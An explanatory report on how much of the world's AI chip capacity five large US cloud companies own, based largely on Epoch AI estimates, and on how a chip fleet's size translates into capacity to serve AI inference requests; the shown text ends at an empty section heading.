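# Ownership of AI chips by large US cloud companies and its effect on AI deployment, competition and governance

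## What does it mean to own AI chips, and why does running AI need so many?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on specialised processors called AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) together own over 70% of the world's computing power for AI, known as compute. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop ChatGPT and Claude, own very little hardware and rent nearly all the compute they use.

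### The chip and the building around it

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and the small multiplications within each large one can mostly be done at the same time. An AI chip therefore has thousands of simple cores working in parallel, while an ordinary central processor has at most a few hundred more versatile ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy paper (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), puts the gain in speed at several orders of magnitude. The most common AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first sold for video games. Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon has one called Trainium. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, which express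 a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic as a multiple of that of one Nvidia H100.

An AI chip is useful only once it is installed in a data centre, a building that supplies it with electricity, removes its heat and connects it to other chips. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares to the demand of about 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI puts the same capacity at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, so each one accounts for about 1.1 kilowatts, a little less than the average home uses. Nearly all of that power turns into heat in tightly packed racks, and many operators now cool the chips with liquid because fans cannot remove the heat fast enough.

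The network matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), stored at one byte each, would need thirteen H100s just to fit in memory, and the chips have to exchange results constantly while they work. Carpinelli and colleagues list power density, cooling, networking and storage as the ways an AI data centre differs from one for websites and databases, and as reasons it costs so much more.

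A company can own AI chips without owning the building that houses them. In an arrangement called colocation, it installs its own machines in a landlord's data centre and pays for space and power. *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Meta contracted for more than 5 gigawatts of cloud and colocation capacity in the first half of 2026. That is over twice what OpenAI was using a few months earlier, and Meta also builds its own data centres.

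### Training happens once, inference at every request

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, often for weeks or months, and adjusts its parameters to improve its predictions. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer a request.

Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and they usually write one token at a time. As a rule of thumb, each token takes two arithmetic operations for every parameter the model uses to process it. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 200 billion operations to write one. A 300-word reply is about 400 tokens, so writing it takes about 80 trillion operations.

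The next person to ask a question costs roughly another 80 trillion. Most older software does not behave like this: once a newspaper has put an article on its website, sending it to one more reader costs almost nothing. A provider of AI can reuse some work when many requests open with the same text, but it has to compute every new answer. So the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people use it, while the cost of inference rises with every request. Twice the requests, for the same model on the same hardware, take about twice the chip time. (Better chips and leaner models bring down the computation per token, sometimes by a lot, so the proportion does not hold from one year to the next.)

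A provider also cannot store computation, so the time a chip sits idle is lost. To answer customers promptly on a weekday afternoon, a provider needs enough chips to meet demand at that time. At best, it can move less urgent work to the night.

Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about equally between inference and research and training, and the inference half served around a billion people. If the same split held at the end of the year, OpenAI had about one H100-equivalent for inference for every 1,150 users. This is a crude average, since it combines people who ask for a recipe once a week with companies that send requests all day. Every developer has to divide its chips between training and inference, because the same chips can do both jobs but can't serve customers while they are training a model. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents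 could carry dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time.

Agents make demand for inference grow much faster than the number of users. An agent is a model that works in a loop, deciding on a step, using a tool such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and reading the result before it decides on the next step. Each step requires more inference. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps to repair a piece of software and writes 400 tokens at each. That is 200,000 tokens, as much as 500 chat replies of 400 tokens, not counting the files, error messages and notes of its own that it had to read. These figures are invented and real tasks vary enormously, but one instruction from one user can easily require hundreds of times as much inference as a chat reply.

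On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described personal agents that would work around the clock on a person's behalf and be simple enough for billions of people to use. Such agents would not be limited, as chatbots are, by how much a person can sit and type in a day, so each person could set off more inference.

### Owners, renters and users

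A company can stand in three different relations to an AI chip, and arguments about "who has the compute" often run them together.

The owner of an AI chip pays for it, bears the loss if it stands idle or goes out of date, and decides whose work runs on it. The clearest example is Google, which develops its TPUs with the chip designer Broadcom, runs them in its own data centres, and divides them among its own products, its research division Google DeepMind and the outside customers of Google Cloud. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind was using between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips.

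A renter has a contract to use chips that somebody else owns. Cloud companies publish prices per GPU-hour for on-demand use, and they negotiate long contracts with large customers, who commit to a minimum spend and often get dedicated capacity in return. Anthropic rents chips on a very large scale. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The prospectus lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the main suppliers, along with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which has large data centres. Compute was Anthropic's biggest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion.

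A company that rents chips has less secure access to them than one that owns them. The prospectus warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the terms of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX from SpaceX's prospectus: Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore count on only three months of capacity from a contract that nominally runs for three years.

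Anthropic has tried to reduce its dependence in two ways. It has written software that moves work between Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips at different suppliers, so that no single one is indispensable. In the autumn of 2026 it also began signing leases for its own data centres, under a plan called Anthropic Direct, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Partners will provide the sites and power and run the buildings. Anthropic would still pay rent, but its landlords would have less reason than a rival AI developer to want the chips for themselves.

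The user buys the service that runs on the chips and may not know or care where they are. An insurance company that has Claude read incoming claims, for example, pays per million tokens or a monthly subscription for each employee, and never contracts for GPU-hours. Of the three, the user is also the freest to leave. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic has committed to paying its suppliers for years ahead, while its customers can leave whenever they like. A renter in this position loses money if demand falls and has to find more chips if demand jumps.

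One company can play several of these roles. Google owns more AI computing power than anyone and still rents some from SpaceX, for $920 million a month according to The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, hold shares in it and buy its models. Meta plays all three roles. It owns a huge fleet of chips, and in July 2026 its finance chief listed outside cloud services and tokens from other companies' models among the reasons for its rising costs.

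### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and the case of Meta

A hyperscaler is one of the largest operators of data centres. Epoch AI counts five in the US: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Most of them spent years renting out ordinary computing before the AI boom, and they have other large businesses to pay for new chips. A neocloud is a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave and Nebius are the best known. Neoclouds own chips too, so a developer that wants to avoid the hyperscalers can rent from them instead, although hyperscalers may also be among their customers. Meta alone has agreed to pay neoclouds roughly $48 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reportedly plans to rent out its AI compute*.

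Meta only partly fits the first label. Its data centres rival those of the big cloud companies in size, but it built them mainly for Facebook, Instagram and its own AI. Carpinelli and colleagues note that some people call it a "quasi-hyperscaler" for this reason. In 2026 Meta moved closer to selling computing power to others. Zuckerberg said in the spring that outside companies were asking to buy compute almost every week, according to TechRadar. By July Meta was reportedly considering two kinds of cloud business, renting out raw chips as CoreWeave does and selling access to AI models running on its own machines. The same month, Constantin (2026) reported that Anthropic was in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute from Meta.

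Meta has since gone further in selling access to its models than in renting out its chips. It told investors at the end of July that its model Muse Spark 1.1 was available to outside developers, so it now sells tokens. Zuckerberg said only that Meta was "potentially selling compute directly", that it had offers well above what it had paid, and that a significant portion of its compute would go to its own models, apps and agents. No rental business of any size seems to have followed by the autumn. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports capital spending of $34.9 billion in the third quarter and mentions no cloud sales, and Forlini's account of Anthropic's suppliers in October does not include Meta. In late 2026 Meta still seems to keep nearly all its chips for itself, so it is a useful comparison with the other four, which have to decide every quarter how much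 to keep and how much to rent out.

### The claim in three links

The belief that owning chips confers power in AI rests on a chain of three links:

1. A company with more AI chips can deliver more AI service: more users, longer tasks, faster answers.
2. A company that delivers more service gains a stronger market position, in customers, revenue and the means to build the next model.
3. Chips and market position together give the owners leverage over everyone who depends on them, and give the governments that have authority over those owners a way to influence AI.

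OpenAI is an awkward case for the chain because it serves around a billion people on chips that belong almost entirely to others. One answer is that the first two links depend on the chips a company can use, whoever owns them, and ownership matters only at the third. The other is that a renter's access to chips depends on its contract, and the difference between renting and owning becomes clear when chips are scarce.

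## How many AI chips do the large US cloud companies own?

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by then, so the five owned about 14 million. Google had about 5 million, a quarter of the world total.

| Owner | Million H100e, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Uncertainty |
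|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | about 25% | TPUs are almost 4 million of this (90% interval: 3.1 to 4.5 million) |
| Microsoft | 3 to 3.5 (calculated) | 15–18% | Rests on analysts' estimates of its Nvidia purchases |
| Amazon | 2 to 3 (calculated) | 10–15% | Trainium volumes are the least certain of the main chip types |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11–12% | Its share of AMD's sales could be anywhere from 30% to 60% |
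| Oracle | about 1 (calculated) | about 5% | Few analysts cover its purchases |
| All five | about 14 | 71% | Firmer than the split among the five |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | about 4% | 90% interval: 0.81 to 0.87 million, based on its own filings |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.55 | about 3% | Based on the capacity of two known data centres |

The calculated rows are rough arithmetic on Epoch AI's inputs. Google and Meta own 7.3 million of the five companies' 14.2 million H100e, which leaves 6.9 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Nvidia chips make up roughly 14 million of the world total. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's share of Nvidia's recent sales at 21% and Oracle's at 7–8%. Applying those shares to the 14 million gives about 3 million H100e for Microsoft and 1 million for Oracle. Microsoft also buys from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. Amazon owns the rest of the 6.9 million. These estimates are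 too rough to show with confidence whether Amazon or Meta owns more.

Google leads because of its TPUs. Without them, it would have about 1 million H100e, no more than Oracle. The other four companies get most of their compute from Nvidia. Google still buys many Nvidia chips, partly because cloud customers ask for them. An industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI thinks Google would rather install TPUs but can't get enough of them to fill its data centres.

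The remaining 29% is spread across many owners. CoreWeave is by far the largest neocloud, and has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next fifteen in the US and Europe combined, but it owns only about a sixth as much compute as Google. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world total. Much of the rest probably belongs to dozens of smaller neoclouds, some of which are outside the US and backed by their national governments. Tesla has told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

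### What an H100-equivalent measures

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the dataset behind these figures, compares chips only by their peak 8-bit speed. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI uses 16-bit speed for chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic.

*AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers because, according to Epoch AI's documentation, developers now use this format widely for inference and the major labs also use it for training. The choice usually matters little, since a chip that is twice as fast as another at 8 bits tends to be twice as fast at 16. The reliance on peak speed matters more, because that figure comes from a specification sheet and a chip reaches it only when data arrive fast enough to keep its cores busy.

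During inference, a chip's cores can easily spend more time waiting for data than calculating. To write each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it then does only a couple of operations with each one. Epoch AI notes that its conversions are most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. They are therefore least accurate for deployment.

H100e doesn't account for differences in memory. Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with more and better memory, 141 gigabytes against 80, and Epoch AI counts the two chips together because their other specifications are so similar. But the trillion-parameter model that needed thirteen H100s just to fit in memory would fit on eight H200s. H100e also leaves out the connections between chips, although Nvidia's newer systems link 72 GPUs in one rack where the older servers had eight. It doesn't reflect software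 either, and an AMD chip and a TPU with the same peak speed can differ a lot in how much useful work a particular customer gets out of them.

Epoch AI has since built an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li applies it to the chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Counting in H100e therefore understated that year's growth in agent capacity by a factor of about 1.8. Newer chips evidently do more inference per H100e than older ones, so ranking owners by the new index would favour the companies that bought most recently.

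### From revenue to chips, and from chips to owners

The hyperscalers rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI works backwards from money.

Epoch AI's estimates start with the sellers. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and the total for the year to January 2025 was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. It assumes a price of $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2024, and $33,000 or more for a chip of the next generation, Blackwell. For Google's TPUs, it uses Broadcom's revenue and estimates the price from the cost of the parts plus Broadcom's profit margin. Google spent about $12–13 billion on TPU chips in 2025 and received roughly 2 million, at a little over $6,000 each. For Amazon's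 Trainium chips, Epoch AI relies on one disclosure of volumes by Amazon, what it knows about large Trainium data centres, and a few analysts.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has provided a check on the first part of this. Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model had 4.3 million and 2.54 million. That is close for an outside estimate, but the two errors do not cancel out, because a Blackwell counts for about 2.5 H100e. Taken at face value, Huang's numbers would add some 850,000 H100e to the world total, nearly another Oracle. (The true gap could be smaller, since some of the Blackwells may have been weaker and cheaper versions.)

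Through 2025, Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainiums to Amazon. Ownership of Nvidia's chips is harder to estimate because Nvidia has said repeatedly that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each of them spends. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in January 2025, with Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google at 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated purchases in 2024 at 485,000 chips for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. In both estimates, Microsoft bought about twice as much as the next-largest buyer.

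Epoch AI averages these estimates and then adjusts them to fit other evidence. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025 to about 13%. If the share had stayed at 11%, the proportion of Meta's capital expenditure going to Nvidia would have fallen, which seemed unlikely in a year when Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI gave Oracle 7–8% because Oracle spent about half as much as Meta that year and, since it leases its buildings, put nearly all of it into equipment. That share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI separately estimates that about 250,000 were installed by September at Abilene in Texas, where Oracle supplies OpenAI. It is plausible that about half of Oracle's purchases went to OpenAI, its biggest customer.

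Bulk discounts also require a small correction. Suppose hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than the price *p* that everyone else pays. The average price is then *p*(1 − *hd*), while a hyperscaler pays *p*(1 − *d*). A hyperscaler therefore gets (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as it would at the average price. With *h* at about a half and discounts of 5–10%, this factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

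Each of these inputs is uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each one from its plausible range, calculates how many chips each company owns, and repeats this thousands of times. The headline figure is the median result, and the interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. For chip sales, the top of the interval is usually about twice the bottom.

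Two companies' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly certain. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI estimates, Microsoft and Meta both own more than estimated, and Microsoft is still ahead. The intervals also depend on the input ranges people chose. Most of the split of Nvidia's chips among buyers comes from two sets of analysts writing in 2024 and early 2025, and the simulation would not reveal a mistake that both made. Omdia's total for Nvidia's 2024 sales was well below Epoch AI's, although it may have covered only part of the year.

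Even if the five companies own only half of Nvidia's chips, the TPU count is at the bottom of its interval, and the only Trainiums counted are the roughly 500,000 H100e at Amazon's largest site in Indiana, the five still hold about 10.6 million H100e out of some 19 million, or 56%. It is therefore safe to say that they own most of the world's AI compute, but the exact figure of 71% is much less certain.

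### Why the share is sometimes 60% and sometimes 71%

Epoch AI has published several figures for the five companies' share of AI chips, which differ partly because they count different chips. The five own around 60% of Nvidia's chips. Including TPUs and Trainiums, nearly all of which belong to Google and Amazon, raises the five companies' share by about ten percentage points.

The other difference, which is harder to explain, is between two figures for the share. The newsletter announcing Epoch AI's ownership data put it at "about two-thirds", up from roughly 60% at the start of 2024, while the chart of the same trend shows 71%, up from 63%. The chart's start and end points are both higher, by a similar proportion, so Epoch AI most likely revised the whole series, rather than the companies buying many more chips between the two publications. Modest changes in assumptions are enough to cause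 such a shift. The correction for bulk discounts alone adds one to two and a half percentage points. In all the versions, the share rose by several percentage points in two years.

### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its maker books the revenue. At that point the chip may only have reached a server assembler, which still has to deliver the finished machine to a hyperscaler for installation. Some of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were therefore not yet in use.

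Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how many AI chips were running at the end of December. If chips take a quarter to go from sale to operation, the total was about 16 million H100e, the amount sold by the end of September. If they take two quarters, it was about 12 million, the amount sold by the end of June. The estimates differ this much because the stock of chips tripled in 2025, so a large part of it was new.

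One quarter seems the better guess for the delay between a chip's delivery and its use. CoreWeave told investors in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by the end of the year it was deploying tens of thousands of Blackwells within weeks. Operators have a strong incentive to install chips quickly, since a chip that cost $30,000 or more earns nothing in storage. But CoreWeave's "weeks" are counted from when the building is ready, so a company that takes delivery before then has to wait longer. With a one-quarter delay, Google would have been running about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025 instead of 5 million, and Meta about 1.8 million instead of 2.3 million.

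Installation delays affect the five companies' share much less. That share rose by only about one percentage point per quarter, so if all buyers took equally long to install their chips, the five companies owned about 70% of the chips that were running. Their share would be lower if they took longer than other buyers.

Two smaller omissions also affect the count. It is too low because it excludes chips that Nvidia has made but not yet delivered, and Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. It is too high because it does not subtract chips that owners have retired, though this probably makes little difference so far, since most of the world's AI compute is less than two years old.

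### A check against Amazon's installation rate

Amazon installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, chief executive Andy Jassy said on the company's earnings call of 29 October 2026, according to a Chinese financial news site's account of the call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). At that rate, Amazon would install more than 6,000 accelerators a day, or about 2.25 million a year. This estimate doesn't depend on Nvidia's revenue or analysts' market share figures.

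Comparing this with Epoch AI's data requires a guess at the average accelerator's computing power. Amazon would be adding 2.25 million H100e a year if each accelerator equalled one H100e, or 5.6 million if they were all Blackwells, at 2.5 H100e each.

Amazon had an estimated 2 to 3 million H100e at the end of 2025. If its stock tripled that year, as the world's did, it acquired two thirds of them, or 1.3 to 2 million, in 2025. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, Amazon would acquire 3.3 to 5 million H100e in 2026, which is within the range that Jassy's figure implies.

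The implied cost is plausible too. Even at Blackwell prices, 2.25 million accelerators would cost about $75–95 billion, and Amazon expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026. So the estimates have the right order of magnitude, but the check is too coarse to show whether Amazon owned 2 million or 3 million H100e. The rate an executive quotes in a record quarter may also well be higher than the average for the year.

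### What has changed since 2025

The 71% figure is nearly a year old. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not final, and its list of new publications, *Our latest work*, includes no later ownership shares up to 3 December 2026. But Epoch AI has kept its estimates of chip sales up to date, and these give an idea of how much the total has grown.

About 4 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world total passed 30 million in mid-2026 and was close to 40 million by the end of September. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports from Epoch AI's data that just over 60 very large data centres had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e in July, roughly 27% of the world's deployed compute, which implies a total of about 44 million. That total probably overstates what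 was running, because the 12 million includes sites that were still under construction. On either estimate, most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026 will be less than a year old, so an ownership table for 2025 covers less than half of it.

Google no longer owns every TPU. Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders for TPUv7s with Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom has spoken of supplying it with 1 gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to about 600,000 chips, or 10–20% of the year's TPU production. At 2.3 H100e each, they would equal about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle's entire stock a year earlier. Parekh (2026) writes in *Google’s TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* that OpenAI now plans to buy TPUs and that Oracle will rent them out. Amazon plans to start selling Trainiums outside its own cloud at the end of 2027.

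TPU production is rising quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e and twice the computing power it shipped the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If total AI chip sales followed their trend, TPUs made up about a quarter of all new compute that quarter.

The hyperscalers' spending has also become a poorer guide to their Nvidia purchases. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, calculates that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers equaled 26.8 cents of each dollar spent, down from 33.2 cents three quarters before. The rest pays for buildings, power equipment, memory and the companies' own chips, so the fall alone does not show how much compute they gained or lost.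 It is unclear whether the five companies' share is now above or below 71%, because Google's TPUs raise it while sales of TPUs to Anthropic and others lower it.

### What counts as owning

Epoch AI assigns chips to the company that controls them, without strict legal or financial criteria. This suits its purpose, but some of the compute in the table has more than one owner. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's larger data centre in Memphis, but Epoch AI counts all of it as SpaceX's. The same ownership question will arise with Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is developing with partners. At Abilene, Oracle buys the chips, and two other companies own or co-own the site. A hyperscaler may also have pledged chips as collateral for a loan.

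The table counts rented chips under the company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic appear only through their suppliers. Hyperscalers also rent chips from other companies. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers, and Meta began signing large contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025. Both can therefore use more compute than they own. The count also omits the chips that Microsoft and Meta design themselves, because those programmes are much smaller than Google's and Amazon's, although Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips.

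Ownership also differs from location. Epoch AI separately estimates from customs records that about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the US since 2022. The similarity to the hyperscalers' 71% share is a coincidence, because American companies run many data centres abroad, and neoclouds, SpaceX and others own many chips inside the US.

Finally, a company's total includes chips that do different kinds of work. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud division. The other half serves DeepMind and older uses such as choosing advertisements. By outside estimates, Meta in mid-2025 used about as much compute to pick posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram as it did for its most advanced AI work. Meta's total of 2.3 million chips includes those that pick posts and advertisements, and using them to run a chatbot would take them away from the business that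 pays for them.

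## How does a stock of chips become service to customers?

The number of customers a chip can serve depends on how long it spends on each request. A model first reads the prompt, meaning everything the user has sent, and then writes the answer one token at a time. The speed of the chip's arithmetic usually limits the reading, and the speed of its memory usually limits the writing.

### Arithmetic limits reading, memory limits writing

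A model can read thousands of tokens together. The chip fetches some of the parameters from memory, applies them to every token in the prompt, and fetches the next ones, so its cores stay busy. At two operations per parameter for each token, a chip can read at most

*U* × *C* / (2 × *N*) tokens per second,

where *C* is the chip's peak number of operations per second, *U* is the share of that peak it reaches in practice (its utilisation), and *N* is the number of parameters. Nvidia lists a peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second in its H100 data sheet. A footnote halves this for models without "sparsity", a pattern of zeros that lets the chip skip half the multiplications. The usable peak for an ordinary model is therefore about 1.98 × 10¹⁵.

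When a model writes, each token depends on the one before, so a chip serving a single user has to fetch every parameter again for each token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the work at one to two operations per byte fetched, while an H100 could do about 590 in the time it takes to fetch one. Even for a small model of 7 billion parameters, *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that an A100, the chip before the H100, could compute around 10,000 tokens per second but can fetch parameters from memory fast enough for only about 145 in a single conversation.

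The remedy is batching, which means writing for many users at once. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for every conversation in the batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time to write one token for each of *b* conversations as the larger of two terms:

*p* × *N* / *B* (fetching the parameters) and 2 × *N* × *b* / *C* (doing the arithmetic),

where *p* is the number of bytes per parameter and *B* is the memory's speed in bytes per second. As long as the first term is larger, extra conversations are free. The two terms are equal at *b* = *pC*/2*B*, which for an H100 and a model with 8-bit parameters is about 295 conversations. Beyond that point, a larger batch slows everyone down and saves nothing.

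That formula assumes short conversations. In a long one, the chip also has to fetch the stored context, usually called the KV cache: intermediate results for every earlier token, which the model keeps so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Each conversation has its own, so batching can't spread the cost of fetching it. If every conversation has *K* bytes of stored context, and memory is the bottleneck, a group of chips with combined memory speed *B* can write at most

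*b* × *B* / (*p* × *N* + *b* × *K*) tokens per second.

### A worked example

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If such a model had 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each, an H100 at 30% utilisation could process at most about 3,000 input tokens per second.

Suppose eight H100s share the work of writing tokens. Together they have 640 gigabytes of memory and can fetch 26.8 terabytes per second. They serve 64 conversations at once, each with 2 gigabytes of stored context, which would be about 12,000 tokens in a model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer for each token. To write one token in every conversation, the chips fetch 100 gigabytes of parameters and 128 gigabytes of context, which takes 8.5 milliseconds. The group therefore writes about 7,500 tokens per second, or 940 per chip.

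| Conversations | Stored context each | Tokens written per second, per chip | Tokens per second, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 GB | 33 | 263 |
| 64 | 2 GB | 940 | 118 |
| 64 | 4 GB | 600 | 75 |
| 200 | 2 GB | 1,340 | 54 |

The same chips produce almost 30 times as much output for 64 users at once as for one, although each user waits about twice as long. Doubling the context cuts output by more than a third. Larger batches increase output, but by less and less. With 2 gigabytes of context per conversation, a chip could not exceed 1,675 tokens per second however many conversations were batched, and the memory would be full at 270 conversations. Even with 64 users, the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of the time.

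All these writing speeds are upper limits. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (Pandey, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared formulas of this kind with measurements on H100s. The formulas missed the real time by an average of 57% for reading and 40% for writing, because they assume peak speeds and leave out fixed delays at every step. If a calculated time is 40% too short, the real time is about 1.7 times as long, and the 940 tokens become about 560. *SLIM* (2026) reports a smaller shortfall for conversations with a lot of context, where a chip used close to 80% of its memory speed on average, which would give about 750 tokens. The reading estimate already includes a discount, since it assumes 30% utilisation.

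If a user submits 3,000 tokens and gets a 400-token answer, reading the input takes about 1.0 chip-second and writing the answer takes 0.4. An H100 running nonstop could handle about 60,000 such requests a day. A 300-token question with a 3,000-token answer involves slightly fewer tokens but takes 3.3 chip-seconds, more than twice as long. The total number of tokens processed is therefore a poor guide to how many chips were needed, unless tokens read and tokens written are counted separately.

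Figures from a real service run by the Chinese developer DeepSeek provide a check on the example. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that its models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in 24 hours in February 2025, on an average of about 1,800 H800s (a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China). DeepSeek already had stored results for 56% of the input tokens, so each chip processed about 1,700 new input tokens and generated about 1,070 output tokens per second. At the example's rates, one chip's work would have needed 1.7 chips. DeepSeek's models use only 37 billion parameters per token, so they should need less computing than the example, and a difference of less than twofold suggests that the example is about right.

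### From eight chips to a fleet

A company with a million H100s can't serve 60 billion of these requests a day. The table follows an imaginary fleet from purchase to use.

| Stage | Assumption | Chips left |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | | 1,000,000 |
| Installed and powered | 20% are waiting | 800,000 |
| Assigned to inference | Half do training and research | 400,000 |
| In a usable location | 10% are in the wrong place | 360,000 |
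| In service at the busiest hour | 10% are spare | 324,000 |
| Busy, averaged over the day | Average load is 82% of the peak | 264,000 |

On these assumptions, about a quarter of the chips are serving customers at any moment, and the fleet handles about 16 billion requests a day, or 16 for each of a billion users. If the users instead gave it agent tasks that each took 500 such requests, the fleet could complete 32 million tasks a day, enough for 3% of users to have one each.

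The first two percentages are based on the earlier estimates for installation delays worldwide and for OpenAI's split between inference and other work. The 82% comes from DeepSeek, which used 278 eight-chip servers at its peak and 226.75 on average. DeepSeek used the servers it didn't need for inference at night for research and training, so the difference between peak and average use need not be waste for a company that also develops models. A company that only serves models has a harder time finding other work for its servers at night.

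The 10% for spare chips is a guess, but the operator needs some spares. A model runs on a group of chips, so one failure can stop the whole group. If a random 1% of chips are out of order, almost 8% of eight-chip groups have at least one that doesn't work. The operator also needs some room for sudden bursts of demand, because new requests have to wait when a batch is full.

Location matters because some customers' data may not leave a country or even a building. Microsoft offers these customers its Sovereign Cloud, and in July 2026 it announced that models from the French developer Mistral would run there, including in environments with no outside connection. Idle chips in a disconnected environment can't serve other customers. For less sensitive work, a provider can send requests from a busy region to one where it is night, as long as the chips there have the right model loaded.

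Offering many models also reduces a fleet's output, because a model that few people use can't fill a batch. Microsoft's catalogue has over 11,000 models. In the worked example, each token costs almost 30 times as much when a group of eight chips serves one conversation as when it serves 64. The provider can either load unpopular models only on request, which makes the first user wait, or keep them loaded and accept the low output. A popular service therefore gets more out of each chip than an unpopular one.

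Because the losses multiply, a change at any one stage affects how many requests the company can serve. If it assigned 30% of its running chips to training instead of 50%, it could serve 40% more requests without buying more chips.

### More service from the same chips

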